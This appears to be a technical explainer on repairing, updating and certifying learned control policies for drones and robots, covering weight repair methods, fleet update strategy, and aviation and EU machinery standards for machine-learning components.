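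A restriction can protect the fleet while engineers work on a lasting repair. In September 2025, Freefly released an urgent update for two safety problems, but a third remained unfixed. Bursts of satellite-positioning corrections could briefly push the Astro drone out of its GPS-assisted flight modes. Freefly's *Astro SB012* (2025) told operators who needed the corrections to change one setting and give up a surveying function until a later version fixed the problem.

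Retraining is the most flexible repair, and it was the right one for the InnoCube satellite, whose policy had to respect stricter rotation limits after launch. Its risk is that a network uses the same weights in many situations, so correcting its behaviour in one can change it in others. For example, a toy policy might set a robot's step height in centimetres as w × r + b, where r is the roughness of the ground. With w = 10 and b = 0, the robot correctly lifts its foot 10 centimetres on gravel (r = 1) and 20 on stairs (r = 2), but on tall grass (r = 1.5) it lifts its foot 15 centimetres when it should lift it 18.

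If engineers train the policy on grass alone until the error disappears, w rises to about 11.4 and b to about 0.9. The robot then steps correctly on grass but lifts its foot 23.7 centimetres on stairs. This 3.7-centimetre error is larger than the one they repaired. A real network has many more weights and can learn all three surfaces, but only if the training still includes gravel and stairs.

Regression tests, which check that a changed policy still does what the earlier version did, can expose such damage, but they can also raise false alarms. If engineers compare two equally good policies in 300 scenarios, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, the new policy will appear worse in about 15 of them. Running both versions under identical simulated conditions reduces this noise, and engineers can repeat the suspicious scenarios under new conditions before rejecting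 the update.

### Editing weights with a guarantee

Instead of retraining, engineers can calculate a small change to the weights that corrects specific outputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear limits. In its example, changing three weights by p, q and r gives these outputs for two inputs:

first output = −0.5 − 0.5p

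second output = −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r.

Suppose the first output must be at most −0.8 and the second at least −0.2. The first condition requires p to be at least 0.6. But p = 0.6 also moves the second output from −1 to −1.9, so q and r have to raise it. The solution with the smallest maximum change is p = 0.6 and q = r = 0.68. The calculation guarantees both outputs but not the output for any unlisted input.

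Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, argue that the modified network design used in this kind of repair can make the output jump between neighbouring inputs, which is unsuitable for controlling a motor. They instead edited one layer of an ordinary network that sets the ankle angle of a powered prosthesis. Their calculation penalizes any loss of accuracy on the training data, since even tiny weight changes can alter behaviour a lot. They repaired the network using 150 recorded samples, then tested it by having a person walk on the prosthesis for ten minutes. Their proof covers only the samples used for the repair, not every step a wearer might take.

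The prosthesis repair limits single outputs, but a robot's mistake may come long before the damage, so a repair may have to change an earlier action. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) does this with ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide all possible states into cells and choose one action for each cell. When a proof of safety fails, ReachECO works backwards until it finds a cell where a different action would keep the machine safe. It then changes only that cell's action and repeats the proof.

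In a simulated cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and changed about 8% of their responses. Fine-tuning, or further training from the existing weights, changed 97% of responses in the same type of controller and 48% in an ordinary ReLU network, even though the training included safe examples from the original controller to prevent unwanted changes. The average change in the ReLU network was as small as with ReachECO, but it was about nine times larger in controllers of the type ReachECO repaired. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can affect far more than the fault, though the amount depends on the network.

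Another simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, yet the proof failed. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original car had a rare fault or the proof was too conservative. Their method has worked only in simulations with few state variables, so it is not yet an option for a vision-language-action model.

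Language models can now edit weights too, without such guarantees. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), two models had to improve a steering network with 253 weights. GPT-6 Astra changed 144 of them. Claude Fable 5.1 discarded the trained network and wrote a controller with 25 non-zero weights. Engineers would have to test it as a new controller, even though it fits in the same file.

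### Learning on the machine

A robot that could correct its own policy would not have to wait for an update. Behdin and colleagues, who favour such continual learning, argue that the world and the machine keep changing, so a frozen policy either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They are answering the objection that a frozen policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before use. Their argument is stronger for a robot out of contact, because nobody can intervene.

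A simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts illustrates the problem. One policy kept learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied it and ran the copy without further learning. With an ordinary joint, the later copies did as well as the policy that kept learning. With the rusting joint, they fell behind because they had not learned to push harder, while the learning policy stayed close to the best possible performance. The pattern held across 30 repetitions.

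However, each copy had trained only with the rust present up to that point. The experiment did not include a frozen policy trained with every level of rust, or one with a memory that adapts to the joint's response, and either might have kept up. The simulator also gave the learner an exact reward at every step. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degrading sensor can corrupt that reward, and they limit their argument to machines whose feedback designers can trust.

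Continual learning also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If a frozen policy completes 300 trials without a failure, that record applies to every later run under the same conditions. A policy that changes every hour never keeps the same weights long enough to build such a record, so engineers would have to rely mainly on a fallback controller or safety filter.

For most robots out of contact, a better compromise is to keep the frozen policy in control while the onboard computer collects data or trains a candidate policy, which engineers can test at the next service visit. Learning during the mission makes more sense when the machine will certainly wear beyond the policy's training range and a simple measurement, such as whether the pendulum is upright, shows how well the policy is working.

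### Delivering the repair

Engineers can send a small network over almost any link. At 100 kilobits a second, sending RAPTOR (8 kilobytes) takes less than a second, while sending GR00T N1.7 (more than 6 gigabytes) takes nearly six days. A technician therefore often has to update large models in person, with a laptop or memory stick.

The robot has to check the update file without contacting its maker. It can do this if the file is a signed image, which is a software package with a digital signature. The maker computes a fingerprint of the package and signs it with a secret key, and the robot verifies the signature with a public key it already has. A valid signature shows that the file came from the maker and has not changed since, but not that the software works. For example, a faulty update from Amazon itself led to two crashes of its drones.

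To install an update safely, the robot keeps the old image, writes the new one to a separate storage area, restarts from the new image and runs a self-test. If the test fails, the robot returns to the old image (a rollback). The self-test should run the policy on a few stored inputs and compare the outputs with known results. This can reveal a damaged file or a numerical problem on that chip, but not a flaw in the policy itself, such as a tendency to fall on ice.

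Rollback is dangerous if the old version has a serious fault. After the 2023 crash, Freefly permanently prohibited flying the Astro on its old firmware, so a drone that rolled back to it would have been grounded. A robot therefore needs a list of forbidden versions, or a minimum version number, that it can check offline.

Different parts of one machine can also have incompatible versions. Freefly's *Software Updates* lists which versions of the battery, remote control and other components work with each Astro release. A learned policy similarly has to match its estimator, sensor calibration and monitor thresholds. Software can also lose functions when nobody updates it. Older versions of the Astro's control app lost terrain following in July 2023, when Freefly switched to another service provider.

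If a fault is dangerous enough, the maker has to ground the fleet until the repair is ready. Freefly's *Astro SB005* (2023) grounded the Astro fleet the day after the crash, and Freefly released corrected firmware a week later. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority ordered operators to keep the drones grounded until they had installed the new firmware, according to a copy of the order in sUAS News' *UK CAA* (2023). Before the release, Freefly ran tests aimed at the fault and flew for more than 50 hours. Even 50 hours without a crash would be consistent with a rate of one crash every 17 hours, so the targeted tests and the known cause were much better evidence that the repair worked.

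### Updating 400 robots

How quickly a repair is delivered can matter as much as its quality. Suppose a company has 400 robots that each run 50 hours a week, and a policy fault occurs once in 10,000 hours. The fleet runs 20,000 hours a week, so it averages two faults a week.

If technicians update the robots evenly over 12 weeks, on average half the fleet still has the old policy during that time. The expected number of faults is 12 weeks × 2 faults per week × ½ = 12. If they finish in one week, the expected number is 1.

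The order of the visits also affects the expected number of faults. Suppose all the faults occur in the 100 robots that work on steep ramps. Updating those robots in the first three weeks reduces the expected number to 3, while updating them last raises it to 21.

The company could also ground each robot until its update. Over 12 weeks this would prevent the 12 faults but lose 120,000 hours of work, or 10,000 hours for each fault prevented. That is far too much if the fault only makes a robot drop a parcel, but not if it could kill someone. The company would lose much less work by keeping the robots off ramps.

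Updating quickly is risky if the new policy has a worse fault. If that fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, a fully updated fleet would have 20 faults a week. The company could first update 20 robots and run them for two weeks, which gives an 86% chance of seeing the new fault at least once. Because of the delay, the old fault would occur about four more times. The trial works only if the 20 robots can report back in that time, so the company would have to choose robots that are easy to reach but work in conditions like those of the remote ones.

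## What aviation standards require of learned components

An aircraft maker usually has to convince an aviation authority that a new policy is good enough to install, while the maker of a warehouse robot can decide this for itself. The authority examines both how well the software performs and how engineers developed it. The established methods for this examination assume that people wrote the software line by line.

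### Why ordinary software assurance fits networks badly

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Under it, engineers write down what the software must do, then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests execute. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the aim as software that implements its requirements "and nothing else".

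Suppose a drone's landing software contains a forgotten line that cuts the motors whenever the altitude reading is negative. The line corresponds to no requirement, so tests based on the requirements may never execute it. If they don't, the coverage measurement shows that the line never ran, and an engineer finds it.

A neural network's code is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies a simple function. Its behaviour comes from the weights, so no line of code corresponds to a particular behaviour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. Full coverage would therefore not reveal that a network cuts the motors in rain.

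Tracing a requirement to specific parameters also fails. The RAPTOR drone network has only 2,084 parameters, but an engineer could read all of them and still not find the ones that keep the drone level.

The amount of evidence required depends on the design assurance level (DAL). Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. The required level also depends on the type of aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a catastrophic failure calls for DAL A on a large passenger aircraft but may call for only DAL C on many small ones. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, writes technical standards for the industry.

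### The process in ED-324

Since 2019, EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International have been developing a joint standard for machine learning. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. It adds a layer between the existing standards for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, which remain unchanged.

The standard applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models plus the data processing they need. On the Abu Dhabi racing drone, this could be the gate-marking network and the code that prepares its images. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a process with roughly these steps:

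1. Engineers define what the constituent must do and check that these requirements are correct and complete.
2. They set quality criteria for the data, collect it, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They design and train the model.
4. They verify the datasets and the trained model against the requirements.
5. They implement the model on the aircraft's computer under the usual software and hardware standards.
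6. They check that the implemented model performs like the trained one.

The operational design domain determines which data the engineers need. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which shares many concepts with ED-324, requires datasets that suit the intended domain and have no critical gaps. Suppose a drone must land by day and at dusk, on grass, concrete and snow, in dry weather and in rain. That makes 12 combinations, and a set of 100,000 images could still contain none showing snow at dusk in rain. Ten conditions with three values each would make 59,049 combinations, so engineers would have to justify the ones they left out.

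EASA's guidance also calls for a measurable limit on how much worse a model could perform on new inputs. For a finished network and n independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple version:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 5%, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million cases.

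This works better for a perception network than for a control policy. A racing drone's policy receives 10,000 inputs in 20 seconds, but they are far from independent, and the policy's actions determine what comes next. Engineers therefore still need closed-loop tests.

The check on the aircraft's own computer is necessary because training usually happens on much more powerful machines with different software. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't do this check one component at a time. For example, an image-scaling program and a network may each pass their own tests, but if the program rounds brightness values differently from the one used in training, the network receives images that differ slightly from those it was trained on. Engineers have to run the assembled system and compare its results with those of the trained model.

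For a control policy, they also have to compare timing. A correct command that arrives 30 milliseconds late would pass a comparison of outputs alone, but the racing drone travels about 85 centimetres in that time.

### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue of ED-324 will not cover most of the learned controllers that have flown so far. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the first issue covers only supervised learning completed before deployment. The committee has left reinforcement learning for the second issue. Makers still have to carry out an ordinary hazard assessment first, and they can't use the standard if the result is development assurance level (DAL) A or B.

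A frozen policy complies with the ban on learning in service. But the exclusion of reinforcement learning rules out the policies that flew the racing drone, the InnoCube satellite and the Astrobee robot. It does not rule out behaviour cloning or training a network to reproduce the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table, because both are supervised learning. RAPTOR is a borderline case, because its final training step was to imitate policies trained by reinforcement learning.

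The aircraft runs the same kind of network however engineers trained it, but the training method affects what evidence they can provide. Much of the evidence in ED-324 concerns a dataset with known correct answers, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such dataset. Engineers would instead need to show that the simulator and the reward were right, and standards for doing that are much less developed.

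*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a University of York method for building assurance cases for machine learning, to reinforcement learning. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. The method can help engineers organise their evidence, but an aviation authority would still have to decide whether that evidence is enough.

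ED-324 is late. In August 2025, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE ran an open consultation until mid-September 2025, and its annual report then gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. It also listed a report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, due by the end of June 2027. A standard that fills those gaps is likely to come later.

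### The European regulator

EASA has tried to write general requirements before approving many applications. It sorts AI systems into levels by the role of the human user. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, and at Level 2, it cooperates with a person who oversees it. At Level 3, it can operate with little or no real-time human intervention (EASA, 2026). A drone that flies a learned policy while out of contact would therefore normally be Level 3.

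EASA's first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025, cover only Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or a second proposal, which would apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

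In June 2026, EASA released the third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment, with new material on reinforcement learning and Level 3. This draft guidance indicates to drone makers what EASA will expect, but it is not a regulation. The previous issue said that EASA would at first accept only systems in which no learned component is at DAL A or B.

In September, EASA also suggested questions that other countries' authorities could ask applicants. One is how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The maker of a connected aircraft can do this by analysing each day's flights, but a machine out of contact needs an onboard monitor and a log that someone reads when the machine returns.

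### The American regulator

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which adapt in operation. The first approvals will be for learned systems in less critical roles. The roadmap names drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights as good places to gain experience.

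Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins used a small neural network to replace a slow algorithm in a program that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Pilots can ignore the advice, so the function is only DAL D. Collins documented the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. The case shows that a learned component can get through the FAA's normal process, but it is a weak precedent for a policy that controls the motors with no pilot watching.

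The FAA is also concerned that ED-324 focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The table applies these characteristics to a hypothetical network that estimates a drone's height from a camera image.

| Characteristic | Question for the height network |
|---|---|
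| Precision | How close are its estimates to the true heights in the development data? |
| Behaviour | What does it output inside its operational design domain, and what does it output outside it, such as over water? |
| Expected error | How large an error should engineers expect on new images? |
| Confidence | How sure are they, statistically, of its estimates? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the estimate change if the image becomes slightly darker? |
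| Data completeness | Does the data cover every height and surface in the domain? |

The FAA's concern is reasonable, since a careful process can still produce a bad network, and compression can change the network after most of the process is over. But tests of the finished network can miss faults that appear only in untested conditions, and records of the training data help engineers find those conditions. ED-324 also requires some evidence about the finished product, including the check on the aircraft's own computer, so the two approaches overlap despite the disagreement.

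Neither regulator has a settled method for learned flight control. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, names flight control and collision avoidance as promising uses but says it is still uncertain how to certify them.

### Rules for drones flown out of sight

In the United States, companies that want to fly drones beyond the operator's sight have largely depended on individual exemptions. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these with general rules for deliveries, inspections and similar flights (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and by law had 16 months to issue the final rule. At the start of December 2026, days before the deadline, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108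 Rule* reported that the rule was still under White House review, which began on 10 July.

A Transportation Department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said the final drone rule would be very close to the published proposal. The rule was delayed partly to avoid tying it to technology that could soon be out of date. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comments in January 2026, it asked about right of way and how drones should detect and avoid other aircraft. The proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some airspace.

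Until the final rule takes effect, Part 108 sets no binding requirements for how a drone handles a lost link or how its maker handles software changes, both of which matter a great deal for learned policies. A rule that required every drone to land or return home as soon as it lost its link would defeat the purpose of a policy that works offline, while a rule that let the drone continue would have to ensure that it could still avoid other aircraft. A receiver on the drone can pick up those aircraft's broadcasts without a network, but the drone would lose any traffic service that it receives over the internet.

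Retraining a policy changes its weights but not its code, so a rule that measured the size of an update by the amount of new code would treat a completely retrained policy as unchanged. EASA's guidance is stricter about hardware changes. If the maker changes the computer that runs the model, engineers must analyse the effects and decide which evidence they need to produce again.

European standards writers are also developing a simpler standard for low-risk aircraft. Many drone companies struggle to turn DO-178C into practical engineering work, according to EUROCAE's annual report. In July 2026, EUROCAE released a draft standard that sets minimum software processes for EASA's "specific" category (*Open Consultation for ED-356*, 2026). This category covers drone flights that are too risky to go ahead without authorisation but don't need the full certification of a passenger aircraft. The committee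 behind the draft has said it wants to define how companies can use AI in such applications.

### Bounding a function that nobody can certify

ASTM F3269 offers a way to avoid many of these problems. The 2017 edition describes how to bound a drone's "complex function", which can be a learned policy, with a monitor and a trusted fallback. According to Cofer, the aim is a design the FAA would trust enough to let manufacturers keep improving the complex function without recertifying the drone. This would make it much easier to repair a policy after a failure.

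The maker still has to provide strong evidence, but most of it now concerns the parts around the policy:

| What the maker has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor covers every serious hazard | Hazard analysis and incident records |
| It detects each hazard in time | Tests with the worst expected delays and sensor errors |
| The fallback can recover from any state in which it takes over | A proof, or tests that start at the edge of the safe region |
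| A failure of the policy can't disable the monitor or fallback | Separate memory and guaranteed processor time |
| The policy and monitor won't be misled by the same fault | Tests that deliberately corrupt each sensor |

Cofer applied the design to an aircraft that steers along a runway or taxiway. A network estimated the distance to the centreline from camera images. Three monitors made their own estimates, one from satellite navigation, one from conventional image processing and one from motion sensors. A selector used whichever estimate had the least uncertainty. If the aircraft was too far off the centreline, or soon would be, the system commanded it to slow down or stop.

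To test this, the team deliberately trained networks badly. A network trained only on morning images had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the design can keep an aircraft safe when its network is bad, but they don't measure how often the design would fail to do so.

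Cofer himself raises the main doubt about this approach, which is whether engineers can build a monitor and fallback that are easier to verify than the network. On a runway they probably can, because the distance to the centreline is a single number that several sensors can measure. Building them would be much harder for a drone choosing a safe landing spot in an unfamiliar garden. A monitor that reliably recognised children, pets and washing lines might need a network as complicated as the one it was checking.

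It is also unclear how much credit a maker would receive for adding a monitor. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA holds that a learned component doesn't qualify for a lower assurance level just because it is part of a larger system.

### Why bounding is not enough

A monitor gives much less protection if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the policy. Suppose a policy issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to handle one in 1,000 of these commands. If the failures are independent, an accident occurs once in 100,000 hours. But suppose a tenth of the dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of them. Accidents then occur about once in 1,000 hours, a hundred times as often, and improving the monitor's software would barely reduce that rate.

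Monitors can share errors even when they use different kinds of sensors. In Cofer's taxiing system, the network and one monitor both used the camera. That monitor's estimate could reset the position used by the satellite monitor, and the motion-sensor monitor started from the best estimate of the other two. If the image processing mistook a dark seam two metres away for the centreline with high confidence, the error could spread to both other monitors. To rule this out, engineers would have to deliberately mislead the camera and check whether any monitor still gave the right position.

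Bounding also covers only the hazards that someone has listed. The spacecraft-inspection filter, for example, had no limit for the laboratory wall. The fallback can create hazards too. An aircraft that stops on a runway may block one that is landing, so Cofer's system first slowed the aircraft when it could, giving the network time to improve its estimate.

A drone can have a perfect safety record and still fail to complete its missions. If the fallback lands a drone safely on one flight in 20, 1,000 flights cause no accidents but leave 50 drones to be collected, some from places that are hard to reach. A retrained policy could raise that rate to one flight in five without weakening the safety argument. Makers who use this design to avoid recertification therefore still need regression tests of the whole mission, and they should record how often the fallback takes over.

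## What robot and machinery standards and EU law require

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), most makers of warehouse robots and similar machines assess their own products, sign a declaration that the products meet the law, and attach the CE mark. Some products need an outside assessor. A robot with a learned component may be one of them, depending largely on whether that component performs a safety function.

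### Failure rates for safety functions

A safety function reduces a risk to people, such as by stopping a wheeled robot when its laser scanner detects someone in its path. If the function fails, the risk may rise. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, bases the required reliability on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether they can usually get out of the way. If a heavy robot could break a leg, and people work near it all day but can usually step aside, the standard requires performance level d, the second-highest of five.

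Performance level d covers average rates of dangerous failure from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ per hour, or between one failure in 10 million hours and one in a million. Safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, covers the same range.

Suppose the scanner fails dangerously twice in 10 million hours, the safety controller once and the brakes three times. That makes six dangerous failures in total, which is within level d. A fleet of 400 robots that each run 50 hours a week would have about 0.6 such failures a year. Each would injure someone only if a person got in the way before the robot or a technician detected the fault.

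Engineers calculate these rates from component failure records, the number of independent channels, and the share of faults that self-tests detect. This works for hardware, which wears out or breaks at random. Software fails whenever a particular situation triggers a fault, so the standards rely on a controlled development process for it instead. That process suits learned policies poorly, as it does in aviation.

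Testing takes too long to show that a learned policy has a very low failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a million hours requires about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. Boston Dynamics' test fleet, which runs 2,000 hours a week, would need about 29 years.

Engineers usually keep the learned policy outside the safety function. The policy chooses the route and speed, while a scanner, safety controller and brakes can stop the robot whatever the policy commands. This is run-time assurance in which the safety function must meet a required failure rate. Keeping learned components out of the safety function is harder when no simple sensor can detect the danger. If a robot arm has to tell a hand from a cardboard box, a neural network that interprets camera images may be the only practical detector, which makes it part of the safety function.

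### What the standards ask of a learned component

None of the documents in this table is law in itself.

| Document | Status | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025), industrial robots and their work cells | Voluntary standard | Reliable safety functions around whatever controls the robot |
| ISO 13482 (2014), personal care robots | Voluntary standard | Wrong autonomous decisions must not create an unacceptable risk |
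| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), AI in functional safety | Guidance only | Classify the AI by its role and by how well known methods can check it |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, successor to TR 5469 | Voluntary specification | Requirements for AI in safety functions, with guidance and examples |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | Voluntary standard | A complete assurance case that independent assessors review |

The previous edition of ISO 10218 applied performance level d to most safety functions by default, while the 2025 edition sets requirements for individual functions. The 2025 edition has no separate approval process for trained networks, so a learned policy can move an arm as long as conventional safety functions limit the arm's speed, force or position where necessary.

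ISO 13482 deals with decisions more directly. Under it, a maker can make a wrong decision less likely or limit the harm it can do. For example, a robot that brings drinks could get better at recognising hot cups, or it could carry every cup in a closed holder, which is much easier to verify. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally.

TR 5469 separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly and AI that cannot affect one. A driving policy backed up by a scanner fits the indirect group better than the last one if it constantly drives at people, because it then relies on the scanner far more often than a careful driver would. The report also sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, the second can be covered by adding other methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third.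 A large vision-language-action model that performed a safety function would be hard to place outside the third class.

UL 4600 was written mainly for road vehicles without a human driver. It requires developers to argue that their product is safe, respond to long lists of possible hazards and omissions, and choose measurements that would reveal false safety claims once the product is in use. It does not prescribe particular tests or failure rates.

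Voluntary standards can be hard to avoid. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, told ZDNet Korea that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification. In the EU, once the Official Journal publishes the reference of a harmonised standard, a machine that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A maker who uses another method has to demonstrate compliance independently.

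### Robots that have to balance

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, because cutting the power can make a humanoid fall. According to ZDNet Korea, the project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Its 36-month schedule would put publication in about May 2028.

The standard will cover two-legged, four-legged and other balancing robots that can fall if they lose power. Franklin said the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, since designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee also has to avoid overlap with ISO 13482 and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. Another ISO working group has begun to look at datasets for humanoids.

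Until then, makers combine existing standards with their own solutions. Mint describes cages, wheeled bases, controlled collapses and a safety system from the chip designer Nvidia. In that system, a "safety brain" exchanges information with the "functional brain" and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Fort Robotics makes controllers that use both the robot's own sensors and others mounted around the workspace. Cobot's wheeled robots move no faster than walking speed and have a modest grip.

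These descriptions come from the companies and include no published failure rates. Cobot's approach is the easiest to check, because low speed and force limit the harm whatever the policy does. Sensors around the workspace suit a warehouse with a reliable local network, but they can't help a robot that leaves the building. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards and cybersecurity.

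### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work of building an assurance case for a learned component into six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the system safety requirements it has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can test on the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
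4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the finished model against the requirements.
6. Install it in the machine and test the whole system.

Each stage produces evidence and an argument connecting that evidence to the top claim that the component meets its safety requirements in a stated environment. If a test fails, engineers may have to return to any earlier stage.

The translation in stage 2 often relies on unstated assumptions. In one example, a car must locate pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the network, this becomes a requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Engineers can test that requirement, but someone also has to show that a car using such boxes would stop in time.

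AMLAS assumes that the system safety requirements are correct, so the assurance case for the whole machine has to provide evidence that they are. The guidance also allows engineers to set less demanding requirements for a learned component if a conventional one provides backup. EASA's position on assurance levels for aircraft is stricter.

AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* extends it to reinforcement learning. In stage 3, the extension replaces the datasets with a training plan, a plan for the developers' own tests, and a verification plan from an independent team. The usual checks on data become checks on whether the simulator reproduces real dynamics, produces inputs like the robot's real ones, covers the working environment, and lets the policy explore enough of it.

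The paper's simulated delivery vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and avoid an obstacle. The obstacle requirement is worded unclearly but appears to allow a collision probability of up to 0.1. If so, 29 independent runs without a collision would support that limit with 95% confidence.

A vehicle that meets the first requirement could still run out of energy on four missions in ten. The paper notes that recovering a damaged vehicle puts people at risk, so the acceptable success rate depends partly on where the vehicle works. A rate of 60% may be tolerable in a yard but would be very poor in a contaminated building.

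### An assurance case for a warehouse robot

If a wheeled robot carrying boxes on an open deck takes a curve with a 1-metre radius at 1.5 metres a second, its sideways acceleration is 2.25 metres per second squared, and a box could slide off and hit someone. A scanner that only checks the path ahead won't prevent this.

The maker could claim that the learned policy drops a box in fewer than one in 1,000 deliveries when the floor is dry and the box weighs no more than 100 kilograms. This table breaks the argument into steps.

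| Step in the argument | Evidence | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes stay on below 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration | Tests with the deck tilted by about 12 degrees, which has a similar effect | A box slides off at a smaller tilt |
| The simulator moves boxes realistically | Measurements of friction and swaying | Real boxes sway longer than any simulated ones |
| The finished policy meets the claim | 3,000 varied deliveries without a drop, using the robot's own computer | One drop, which raises the number of deliveries needed to about 4,700 |
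| The claim holds at the customer's site | A survey of floors and boxes, then records from a load sensor | Three drops in the first 500 deliveries |

Three or more drops in 500 deliveries should invalidate the whole claim for that site, because a policy that drops one box in 1,000 would produce that many only about 1.4% of the time. The maker should set this limit before delivering the machine, when it is less tempted to explain away the drops.

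Without a load sensor, a robot out of contact might drop ten boxes and record ten completed deliveries, so the absence of complaints would be weak evidence that it is reliable. Because the maker may not see the records for months, the robot should count its own drops and turn more slowly once it reaches a set limit on drops.

A conventional speed limiter in curves would be better if the tilt tests are sound. The maker could then prove that the robot's acceleration stays below 2 metres per second squared and would need much less evidence about the policy.

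### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse robots and factory humanoids but excludes aircraft, seagoing vessels, and machines specially designed for military or police use or for temporary laboratory research. A delivery drone therefore stays under aviation rules.

The EU's machinery regulation has special rules for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. When such a system is built into a larger machine, the rules apply only to that system. A third party must assess these products, according to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law. The assessor can examine a sample design, the maker's full quality system or each individual machine.

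The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), on a commercial compliance blog, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also the far more common systems that are trained beforehand. The answer could determine whether the maker of a person-detection network that does not learn after deployment needs an outside assessor.

The narrower reading, which excludes frozen networks, fits the text better. The required risk assessment covers hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" after sale, and a frozen network doesn't evolve. But the regulation also allows lawmakers to put a technology on the strict list because methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. That reason applies to frozen networks too, so a maker who relies on the narrower reading takes a legal risk.

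Even on that reading, a separately sold person detector may need outside assessment. Its maker can avoid the assessment only by following harmonised standards or official specifications that cover every relevant requirement, and there may be none that fit a learned detector.

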